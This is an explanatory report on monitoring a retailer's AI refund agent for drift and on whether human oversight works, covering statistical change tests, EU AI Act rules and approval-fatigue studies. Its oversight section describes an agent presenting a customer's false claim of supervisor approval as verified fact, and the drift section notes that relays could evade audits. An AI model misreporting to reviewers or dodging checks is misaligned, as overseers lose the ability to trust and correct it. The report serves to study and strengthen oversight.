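Detecting drift starts with a record of how the agent behaved when it was approved, which the retailer never kept. The operator compares later behaviour with that record, looks for the cause of any difference, and then accepts the new behaviour, returns to the old version or restricts the agent.

Specialists think this kind of work is good value. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports rankings by leaders in industry, government and civil society, who placed a risk framework for agents, including continuous monitoring, fourth for cost-effectiveness and tenth for importance. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells monitoring for agents.

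### Versions and baselines

The retailer first gives one version number to the whole configuration it approved. The record behind that number covers:

- the dated model version, the company that serves it, and settings such as reasoning effort
- the agent's instructions and the scaffold's code
- the tool definitions and the versions of connected services
- the contents of the agent's memory on the day of approval
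- the limits in the policy software.

Any change to the list produces a new number, and the scaffold attaches the current number to every case. If the agent starts passing fewer cases to staff on 12 March, the retailer can look up what changed just before.

Version pinning means using a fixed version of a component instead of always using the newest. The retailer can pin its own instructions and, if the provider offers dated versions, the model, but not the provider's servers or another company's order system. A pinned model is available only until the provider withdraws it, so the retailer should test the replacement while both are available.

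The baseline consists of a record of live behaviour and a set of test results. Four ordinary weeks would give 56,000 cases for the live record. A single day is a poor baseline because Monday's complaints may differ from Saturday's.

The retailer should also record the results for each type of complaint. Suppose the agent passes 10% of simple complaints and 35% of complicated ones to staff. If 80% of complaints are simple, staff receive 15% of all cases. If the simple share rises to 95%, staff receive about 11%, even though the agent treats each type as before.

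The baseline stays fixed until a named person approves a new one. Otherwise it would drift along with the agent.

### A fixed test set

For the second part of the baseline, the retailer could take 500 past cases and have experienced staff agree on the right outcome for each. The set should include cases that belong with staff, refunds close to the limits and emails with planted instructions. The agent works through them on a test copy that can't move real money. Because its answers vary, it needs several runs of each case, and the baseline is the spread of results. (How many runs a release test needs is a separate question.)

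The retailer might run 50 of these cases every night, and all 500 once a month and before any planned change. Since the cases never change, different results must come from chance, the agent or something connected to it. Live behaviour also depends on the incoming cases, so the two comparisons together help narrow down the cause.

| Test results | Live behaviour | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
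| Changed | Changed | The model, instructions, tools or memory |
| Unchanged | Changed | The mix of complaints, or something the test copy lacks |
| Changed | Unchanged | Types of case that are rare at the moment |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Nowhere yet, though both comparisons can miss small changes |

The agent's memory is the part most likely to be missing from a test copy. The retailer can run the set once with the memory saved in January and once with today's. If only the second run gives different results, the notes in memory are probably responsible.

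A fixed set of test cases becomes less useful over time. Developers see which cases fail and adjust the agent's instructions until those cases pass, and a set from January contains none of the complaints that first appeared in May. The retailer can hide part of the set from its developers and put new cases in a second set, so the old one stays unchanged for comparison.

### Testing whether the provider has changed the model

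Customers can't directly confirm that a provider still serves the version they chose, but they can test it statistically.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed sending the same prompts to an API and to a trusted copy of the model. Their test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token. It then calculates:

distance = R + A − 2B

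R is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy to the same prompt, A is the same average for the API, and B is the average similarity between an answer from the trusted copy and one from the API. If both run the same model, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from one source, and the distance is close to zero. The test can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time to find out how large a distance chance could produce.

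With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting altered models, such as compressed or watermarked versions. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one of four Llama models served by one provider. Each audit cost less than $1. Some endpoints were further from Meta's original than an entirely different model would have been.

Meta publishes Llama's weights, so a trusted copy existed. The retailer has no such copy of a closed model, but it can save answers from the API in January and use them as the reference. Comparing later answers with these would reveal a change since January, but not whether the January model was the one advertised.

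Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use the log probabilities that some APIs return, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several tokens. They send the letter "x", ask for one token and compare the average log probabilities before and after a given moment. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the method by Gao and colleagues.

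One study tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody confirmed the changes. Two providers replied to questions about earlier changes but declined to give details. One of them said it makes changes regularly. The study's method works only where the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of reachable endpoints did so.

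Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes in a model using only the text of its answers. They search for prompts where two first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest randomness setting, such a prompt can produce either token, but after even a tiny change in the model it produces only one. Daily checks of 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes in eight. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these, a redirect from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. In a separate survey, the method found no suitable prompt on about a fifth of the endpoints.

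Some customers buy access through a relay, a reseller that passes requests on to other companies and could substitute a cheaper model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so the pattern of choices helps identify the model. An audit takes five questions and 250 requests, and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the models they priced. For some models, a small change to the settings or the hidden instructions raised an alarm even though the model hadn't changed. A dishonest relay could also recognise the questions and send only those to the genuine model.

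Customers who can run an open-weight model themselves have stronger ways to check their provider's copy. *DiFR* (2025) points out that if both copies use the same random seed, the output becomes almost completely predictable, which makes it hard for a provider to cheat undetected.

All of these tests can miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, a check of 15 independent requests would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one misrouted request. When the error peaked at 16% of requests, the chance would have been about 93%. The real chances would have differed because the error did not affect each request independently.

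An alarm also does not show whether the agent now makes worse decisions. A harmless server upgrade can set one off, and a change that affects refunds may come from the agent's memory, which these tests do not check. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recommend their method as a cheap first check that leads to a fuller investigation. For the retailer, that investigation means rerunning the 500 cases.

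### Measuring a change in live behaviour

Suppose that in April, partway to the June figures, the agent refunds 70% of cases, sends replacements in 22% and passes 8% to staff. In January the split was 60%, 25% and 15%. The population stability index, a common measure of drift in predictive models, combines the changes into one number:

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

Here p is a category's share in the baseline, q is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum runs over all categories. Every term is zero or positive, because q − p and ln(q/p) have the same sign.

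| Outcome | January (p) | April (q) | (q − p) ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 60% | 70% | 0.015 |
| Replacement | 25% | 22% | 0.004 |
| Passed to staff | 15% | 8% | 0.044 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Analysts conventionally treat an index below 0.1 as no cause for concern. The April result is well below that, even though staff now see 160 cases a day instead of 300. In June, when the split is 70%, 25% and 5%, the index reaches 0.125 and triggers the alarm, but by then staff see two-thirds fewer cases than the original 300 a day.

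A two-proportion test looks at one category at a time and asks whether chance could explain the difference:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The two shares are p₁ and p₂, the numbers of cases are n₁ and n₂, and p̄ is the share in both periods combined. With 2,000 cases from each period, z for the share passed to staff is (0.15 − 0.08) / 0.0101, or about 6.9. If nothing had changed, z would fall outside the range from −2.58 to 2.58 only about 1% of the time, so a value of 6.9 practically rules out chance.

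The index and the test disagree because they measure different things. The index measures the size of the overall shift, and its 0.1 level doesn't depend on the number of cases. With 2,000 independent cases in each period, chance alone would push the index above 0.006 only about 5% of the time, and the April value is ten times 0.006.

A lower alarm level would help, but the index would still treat all outcomes alike, even though a shift between refunds and replacements mainly affects costs and a fall in the cases passed to staff weakens oversight. A standard should therefore require operators to name the measures that matter for safety and set a limit for each, in addition to any overall index. For the refund agent, these measures could include the share of cases passed to staff, the share of refunds without a return, the error rate in sampled refunds and the number of requests the policy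 software refuses.

The two-proportion test has the opposite weakness, because with enough cases it detects trivial changes. If the retailer compared two four-week periods of 56,000 cases each, a fall from 15% to 14.4% would give a z of about 2.8, although staff would see only 12 fewer cases a day. An alarm should require a change that is unlikely to be due to chance and large enough to matter. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use such a double condition.

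### Catching slow change

A daily comparison can miss a decline that moves only slightly each day. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page described in 1954, adds up small shortfalls until they become noticeable. For the number of cases passed to staff, the rule could be:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (300 − xₜ) − 8)

Here xₜ is the number of cases passed to staff on day t, and 300 is the baseline. The total S starts at zero and can't fall below it. The 8 is an allowance for ordinary variation, equal to half the standard deviation of about 16 cases a day. An alarm goes off when S passes 80, which is five standard deviations.

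Suppose the number of cases falls by exactly one a day. For the first eight days, the shortfall stays within the allowance. The total rises by 1 on day 9 and by 2 on day 10, and it passes 80 on day 21. Staff receive 279 cases that day, which looks normal by itself. A rule that compared each day separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would need a difference of about 41 cases and would not trigger until day 42.

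If daily numbers vary independently around a steady 300, this chart raises a false alarm about once every two and a half years. Clustered complaints would cause more false alarms, so the retailer should first try the settings on its past records.

### The cost of false alarms

Drift monitoring produces more false alarms as the retailer adds measures. If it tracks 30 independent measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The duty manager would face false alarms on roughly 95 days a year and would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

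Measures are often correlated in practice, so the true figure is probably below 26%. For example, when the agent refunds more cases, it usually passes fewer to staff. One real change can also set off several alarms at once, and the system should combine these alarms into a single message.

The retailer could cut each measure's false-alarm rate to a thirtieth of 1%, which would bring the total back to about 1% of days, but it would then miss more real changes. For example, the number of cases passed to staff would have to fall by about 57 in a day, rather than 41, to set off an alarm. It might be better to alert the manager immediately when any of four or five safety measures sets off an alarm, and to leave the rest for a weekly review.

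Frequent checks can also produce many false alarms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made about 375,000 hourly comparisons, so a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced thousands of them. They counted a change only if their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. That threshold keeps false alarms rare, but they probably missed smaller changes.

An auditor can check whether the retailer has struck a reasonable balance between catching drift promptly and avoiding false alarms. The auditor replays January's records on a test copy of the system, relabelling some cases so that the share passed to staff slides from 15% to 8%. The alarm must reach the named manager within the time the retailer has promised. The auditor then replays a month of unaltered records to count the false alarms.

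### From an alarm to a decision

When a safety metric crosses its limit, the retailer should restrict the agent before investigating, for example by requiring approval for small refunds, because the agent will handle another 14,000 cases if the investigation takes a week.

The retailer starts the investigation by checking the version record and rerunning the test set. If something changed, it can restore one component at a time on the test copy until the old results return. This works for instructions, tools and memory if the retailer kept copies, but it may not work for a model the provider has withdrawn. Staff should also read a sample of the cases that triggered the alarm, because neither comparison can show whether the new decisions are wrong.

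There are then three possible decisions:

- The retailer accepts the change if the new behaviour is at least as good. Perhaps staff used to receive many simple cases that the agent now handles correctly. A named person approves the new baseline and gives reasons.
- It rolls back if the old version is still available and the new one is worse. Refunds already paid stay paid, so it also has to review those cases.
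- It keeps the restriction if it can't find the cause or can't go back.

Doing nothing is not one of the listed options, because a manager who closes an alarm and makes no decision has in effect accepted the new behaviour without anyone signing off on it.

### Changes that call for a new test or a new approval

The retailer shouldn't wait for an alarm when it already knows that something has changed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, sorts changes into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the organisation, including who oversees the system. The organisational layer is easy to forget. If the retailer halves the team that reviews larger refunds, technical tests will give the same results as before, but the system will no longer have the oversight on which its original approval was based.

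Re-testing means running the test set again. Re-approval means that a named person decides again whether the agent may keep its autonomy. The table shows a workable way to divide re-testing from re-approval for the refund agent.

| Change | Test | New approval? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or an alias that now refers to another model | All 500 cases | Only if the results fall outside limits agreed in advance |
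| New instructions, reasoning settings or way of storing memory | All 500 cases | Only if the results fall outside those limits |
| Unexplained alarm from a test of the provider's API | All 500 cases | Yes, if the results have changed |
| New tool, wider credential or higher refund limit | New cases for the new power, plus the old set | Always |
| New purpose or new group of customers | A new test set and a new baseline | Always |
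| Weaker safeguard or fewer reviewers | A test of the safeguard, or of the reviewers' workload | Always |
| Twelve months since the last approval | All 500 cases, compared with the approved baseline | Always |

Small refunds stay in the approval tier until the results are in. The retailer can avoid this delay by testing a planned change before it goes live.

### Substantial modification in EU law

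The AI Act makes a similar legal distinction for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider must have such a system assessed against the Act's requirements, in what is called a conformity assessment, and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The 2026 amendments also changed this article, so providers should check the current wording.

According to CERRE, a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

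CERRE describes a retailer that buys a high-risk system for screening job applications. The vendor later replaces the underlying model with a newer one, and accuracy changes significantly. Whether the replacement counts as a substantial modification depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated. If the retailer itself makes a substantial modification, it legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

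Like other rules on change, this one does not cover drift that begins without a modification to the system. For example, the system's rankings could get worse if applicants start writing their CVs with AI.

The Act's rules on post-market monitoring come closer. *Article 72*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text from before the amendments, requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. Deployers may supply the data. But providers choose what to measure, and one that tracked only an overall index could miss a fall in the cases that reach a person.

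The Commission must adopt guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin, according to a question-and-answer page on *Article 72*. It must also write guidelines on substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. Technical standards are late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

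### Approving changes in advance

Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after its release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified and documented them at the first assessment. The general definition of a substantial modification similarly excludes any change that the provider foresaw in that assessment.

Medical-device regulation uses the same idea. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to others, including one that detects when patients on the ward are getting worse. The maker of the first system updates it under a change plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward system's alarm thresholds are based on the old scores, so it may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it. A change plan therefore has to include tests of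 the other systems that use the output.

A plan for the refund agent could look like this, with invented figures:

- It permits newer versions of the same provider's model and edits to the agent's instructions. It doesn't permit new tools, higher limits or new purposes.
- Each new version must pass the 500 cases, with no more errors than the approved version and no successful prompt injection.
- The new version then handles a fifth of live cases for a week, about 2,800, while staff approve its refunds. The share it passes to staff must stay between 13% and 17%.
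- The retailer checks that its fraud software, which reads the agent's notes, still works as before.
- The old version stays available for 30 days.
- A named manager approves the plan, which expires after a year.

If a new version meets every condition, the software can restore the agent's normal limits without another meeting, because the manager has already agreed to them. The danger is a plan so broad that it permits almost anything. For example, an auditor cannot check a plan that permits "model improvements" without naming a test or a limit. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to scope the first assessment.

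### When providers update too often

Many companies would object that AI changes too quickly for repeated approval. CERRE argues that frequent updates are part of building and maintaining AI, and that too broad a definition of substantial modification would discourage improvements. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient rule. The argument is still good, because if every update needed a full assessment, companies might put off security fixes and leave agents running with known flaws, which could be more dangerous than using an untested correction.

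The available figures suggest that re-testing, at least, is manageable. The 37 suspected changes that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found amount to about one per endpoint every 14 months. The later study found eight changes in 23 days, which would be about 2.4 per endpoint a year if that rate continued, though its sample is small and leans towards cheap services. Both methods miss some changes, and neither covers the customer's own edits to instructions and tools. Even so, if one run of a test case cost five cents, five runs of all 500 cases would cost $125, which the retailer could afford every week.

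Staff time is the main cost of retesting, and a change plan saves most of it by having staff review only results outside the agreed limits. An urgent security fix can go live immediately, with small refunds requiring approval until the tests finish.

Small updates can still add up. If seven updates in a row each lowered the share of cases passed to staff by one percentage point, the share would fall from 15% to 8%. A retailer that compared each version only with the previous one could approve all seven, because no single change would be large. CERRE suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to the compliance burden. For the refund agent the extra work is small, because the retailer can compare each new version with the January baseline as well as with the previous version.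 With a lower limit of 13%, the third update would fail because it would bring the share down to 12%.

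## Human oversight: what is required and whether it works

Many of the refund agent's safeguards depend on staff, who approve the larger refunds, sign off new versions of the agent and receive the alarms about drift. These safeguards work only if staff notice when something is wrong, and recent evidence suggests that they often don't.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

A company can have a person approve an agent's actions, watch it work or review its work afterwards, or give someone the power to stop it. Most companies will need a mixture of these.

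- With approval, nothing happens until a person agrees. Only this arrangement can prevent the very first mistake, but it costs staff time on every request.
- With live supervision, the agent acts and a person can step in. This suits work where harm builds up slowly. A refund takes about a second, so a supervisor can't stop the first bad one but might stop the twentieth.
- With later review, a person checks finished cases or a sample of them. The reviewer can take more time, but the money has already left the account.
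- With a power to stop, a person doesn't look at individual cases and acts when an alarm goes off or customers complain.

NIST uses "human-in-the-loop" for approval and "human-on-the-loop" for live supervision. If the refund agent spreads its 2,000 daily cases evenly over 24 hours, it finishes one every 43 seconds. Four or five full-time employees could take turns watching every case, but they would have too little time to look up many orders, and the retailer would gain little by using the agent instead of having them answer the emails.

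### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act devotes one article, *Article 14*, to human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's official online text of the article, as of July 2026, has five paragraphs. The refund agent probably falls outside the article, so the retailer's software for sorting job applications is a better example.

Paragraph 1 requires systems to be designed, with suitable screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Software that showed recruiters its rankings only after the rejection letters had gone out would not meet this requirement.

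Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The retailer's own financial losses are not among these risks. The paragraph covers intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, so oversight does not replace accurate software.

Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

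Paragraph 4 contains most of the detail. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people in charge of oversight to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Example with job applications |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | A recruiter knows that the software handles career breaks badly and notices when it ranks all such applicants low. |
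| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | The recruiter knows that a score of 92 makes an applicant look better than the CV does. |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows whether 92 is a rank or a probability. |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can interview someone the software rejected. |
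| 4(e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure | The recruiter can stop a run without leaving half the applicants rejected by mistake. |

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent, trained and authorised people must verify it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

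The two-person rule is the only part of Article 14 that contains a number. The article doesn't use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", require a person to approve each decision, or set a minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch. Clause 4(b) is especially weak because a provider could probably meet it with a warning in the manual, and people who know about a bias can still have it.

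Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, companies that use the system ("deployers") must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The article doesn't define "support", but it could reasonably include enough time to read an application.

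### What the official guidance adds

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human control points throughout an agent's work: live monitoring and interruption, mandatory approval at decision steps, and auditing and reversal afterwards. Under their guidance, several agents must agree on an action with moderate stakes, and a high-stakes action also needs a person's approval. Requests to delete logs stay quarantined until someone approves them. The agencies also recommend regularly testing whether an agent can bypass human review.

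NIST focuses on procedure. Its May 2026 essay suggests approval workflows, escalation paths, emergency procedures and traceable decisions. A log would connect each approval to the original request and the resulting action. NIST offered these ideas for discussion and has not adopted them.

Singapore's guidance deals most directly with the human reviewers. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), whose May version incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies, states that people cannot continuously oversee every agent workflow at scale. It recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether the oversight still works. It also recommends monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond.

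Override rates and response times are easy to collect, but they are only indirect measures of whether reviewers check what they approve. A reviewer who refused one refund in 20 at random would have an override rate that looked normal. A two-second response to a $400 refund is good evidence that nobody checked the order, but a ten-minute response may only mean that the reviewer was doing something else.

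The framework's example from Dayos, a company that automates business software, adds a useful criterion to the usual ones of impact and reversibility: whether a person can realistically review the action at each step. Dayos sorted its internal IT requests into three groups. Its agent resolves 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer signs off the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The example doesn't include how many errors the audits or the engineers caught.

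### Older research on automation bias

In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) links automation bias to people's excessive trust in systems that have worked well before. The problem therefore tends to grow as an agent improves. A reviewer who has seen 300 correct refunds in a row can reasonably expect the next one to be correct.

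The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in the 1990s, drawing heavily on aviation. They separated errors of omission from errors of commission. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation didn't report it. For example, a reviewer might overlook an earlier refund because the agent's summary doesn't mention it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a reviewer approves a $400 refund for a kettle although the order record on the same screen gives its price as $40.

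In a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green used such findings to criticize the rules themselves. Green argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore do harm, in Green's view, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt and shift the blame for its errors to the employee who uses it. Green proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit the plan to democratic review.

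Green's demand for evidence applies just as well to companies. Anyone who proposes human approval as a safeguard should have to show that the approvers catch errors. However, Green was writing about government algorithms, many of which only advise an official, and unlike a government, a retailer has no electorate to consult about its refund decisions.

### How people respond to an agent's requests

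The best recent figures come from Anthropic's Claude Code, which for a long time asked users by default before running a command or editing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate is compatible with careful review. If 1% of proposed refunds were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task, which is more informative. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently read it. Users see a plan once, when they are thinking about the whole task, whereas a permission request interrupts something else.

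Many users also turn off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. A standard that required approval but let each employee switch it off would have little effect on these users.

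Anthropic then tested directly whether people catch dangerous requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

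The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many routine requests. But the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even at the start, when they had little reason to be tired, so shorter shifts alone would not have fixed the problem.

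Reviewers may do better in a real job, because the testers weren't protecting their own code and faced no consequences for mistakes. An experienced refund clerk may also understand a refund better than a tester understands an unfamiliar command. Anthropic published the study in the announcement that made its AI reviewer the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous request at random. If not, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

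Even so, the sample is large and the gap is very large. A retailer that believes its own staff would catch most harmful refunds could test this with the same method.

### From approving to watching

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of the agent's turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

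Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have switched from approving individual actions to actively monitoring the agent. It argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It says regulators should ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells the agent and would benefit from this approach, but the approval figures give its argument some support.

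The interruptions are weaker evidence of good oversight. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and some people interrupted because they already had enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Nobody measured how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

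The approach also suits programming better than payments, because a programmer can run the code, compare it with the old version and undo a change before release, whereas the refund clerk usually cannot undo a refund after the money has gone.

People tend to supervise AI agents less on harder tasks. The law firm CMS, in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, summarises the January version of Singapore's framework as calling for more human involvement in more complex tasks. But among Anthropic's business customers, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these estimates and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

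Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help when the agent is unsure, but they don't protect against an agent that is confidently wrong or that an attacker has hijacked, so a standard shouldn't count them as oversight.

### When the agent's explanation misleads the reviewer

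Reviewers often learn about a case from the agent whose work they are checking. They may therefore approve a harmful action because the agent explains it persuasively, a risk that OWASP's agentic list calls "human-agent trust exploitation". In their announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident for six of the ten risks on the list, but not for this one, so it is unclear how often it happens.

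For example, a customer might ask the refund agent for $480 and falsely write that a supervisor called Dana agreed to it on the phone. The agent can't check phone calls, but it writes in its summary: "Loyal customer. Supervisor approval confirmed. Refund recommended." The reviewer has 30 seconds, sees nothing alarming and approves the refund, because the agent has presented the customer's claim as a verified fact.

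The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that developers typically train language models to produce text like the text people rate highly, not to recognise the limits of their knowledge. A wrong answer can therefore be as well written as a right one, even without deliberate deception by the agent or a technical attack.

Asking the agent for more explanation could make oversight worse, because the reason it gives can mislead the reviewer. GovTech's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (2025), from Singapore's government technology agency, recommends an approval screen that shows what will happen, why the agent chose the action and what the consequences could be. It also requires that the agent can't bypass the approval and that a log records every decision. Most of this is sensible, but the screen should show the facts from the order system first and the agent's reason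 below them, labelled as unverified.

### How much review the retailer can afford

Staff decide 400 larger refunds a day. The agent proposes 380 of these, and staff issue the other 20, which are above $500, themselves. Deciding all 400 takes 3.3 hours at 30 seconds each, or 33 hours at five minutes each, which is the working day of nearly five people. The agent also passes staff about 300 other cases a day.

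If 1% of the 400 daily refunds are harmful, there are four harmful refunds a day. Reviewers who catch half of them let two through each day, or more than 700 a year.

Slower review catches more harmful refunds, but it is expensive. Suppose reviewers catch half of the harmful refunds when they spend 30 seconds on each review and 90% when they spend five minutes. The slower reviews would catch 3.6 a day instead of 2 but take 30 more hours, or almost 19 hours for each additional harmful refund caught. At $25 an hour, the retailer would spend about $470 to stop each one, which is usually more than the refund itself.

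The retailer does better if its staff spend more time on suspicious refunds. Suppose ordinary software flags 80 refunds with warning signs, such as a new account, several earlier refunds or an amount above $300, and these include three of the four harmful ones. Staff spend five minutes on each of the 80 and 30 seconds on each of the others.

| Method | Hours a day | Harmful refunds caught, of 4 | Extra hours per extra catch |
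|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds for every refund | 3.3 | 2.0 | – |
| Five minutes for 80, 30 seconds for 320 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Five minutes for every refund | 33.3 | 3.6 | 19 |

The mixed method catches nearly as many fraudulent refunds as the slowest method, in less than a third of the time. It relies on warning signs that fraudsters will try to avoid, so the retailer should also send some randomly chosen refunds for the longer review.

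These catch rates are invented. If the retailer's reviewers did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, quick approvals would let through about 3.5 of the 4 harmful refunds each day.

Staff can also approve a plan instead of many separate payments. During a kettle recall, a manager could decide once that, for the next two weeks, customers with an affected model get refunds of up to $80. The manager would have a reason to think about that decision, and the policy software could apply it to every case.

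### Requirements that test the reviewers

The rule "A human must approve refunds above $50" is easy to audit because the log shows whether each of these refunds was approved. But a company could comply by having someone approve every refund without reviewing it. The requirement also needs a measure of whether the approval step stops any refunds.

Planted test cases provide one. The retailer inserts harmful refunds into the normal queue, and the payment software cancels any that a reviewer approves. Staff should know that the retailer does this, but not when. The best test cases are real past errors with the names and details changed, because obvious fakes would make the reviewers look better at catching errors than they are.

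A handful of test cases is too few to estimate reviewers' catch rate reliably. If reviewers catch 20 of 40 planted cases, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. Reaching 100 cases a quarter means planting just over one a day.

The results are a more reliable measure of the team than of any one reviewer. If four reviewers see 25 planted cases each, a reviewer who catches 80% on average will still score below 70% about 11% of the time by chance. A manager who disciplined people based on one quarter's scores would punish some good reviewers and encourage everyone to refuse honest customers to be safe. The retailer should therefore also check a sample of refusals.

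A version of these requirements for the refund agent could look like this, with invented figures:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The approval screen takes the price paid, delivery date, earlier refunds and payment card directly from the order system and shows them above the agent's summary. | Give a test agent's summary false figures. The screen must still show the true ones. |
| Reviewers catch at least 80% of planted harmful refunds each quarter, over at least 100 cases. | Read the results and plant ten of the auditor's own cases. |
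| Nobody decides more than 40 refunds without a break or more than 100 a day. | Check the times in the approval log. |
| Reviewers can refuse any refund without a manager's permission, and no target rewards them for speed. | Read the staff targets, look at what happened after refusals and interview reviewers in private. |
| Reviewers know how to decide a refund without the agent and do so for several hours a month. | Compare the training records with the duty roster. |

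With a limit of 100 a day, the retailer needs at least four reviewers. If only two come to work, the remaining refunds have to wait. Otherwise reviewers would exceed the limit on the busiest days, when they are most likely to rush. The figure of 40 is a starting point, which the retailer can adjust by comparing catch rates early and late in a shift.

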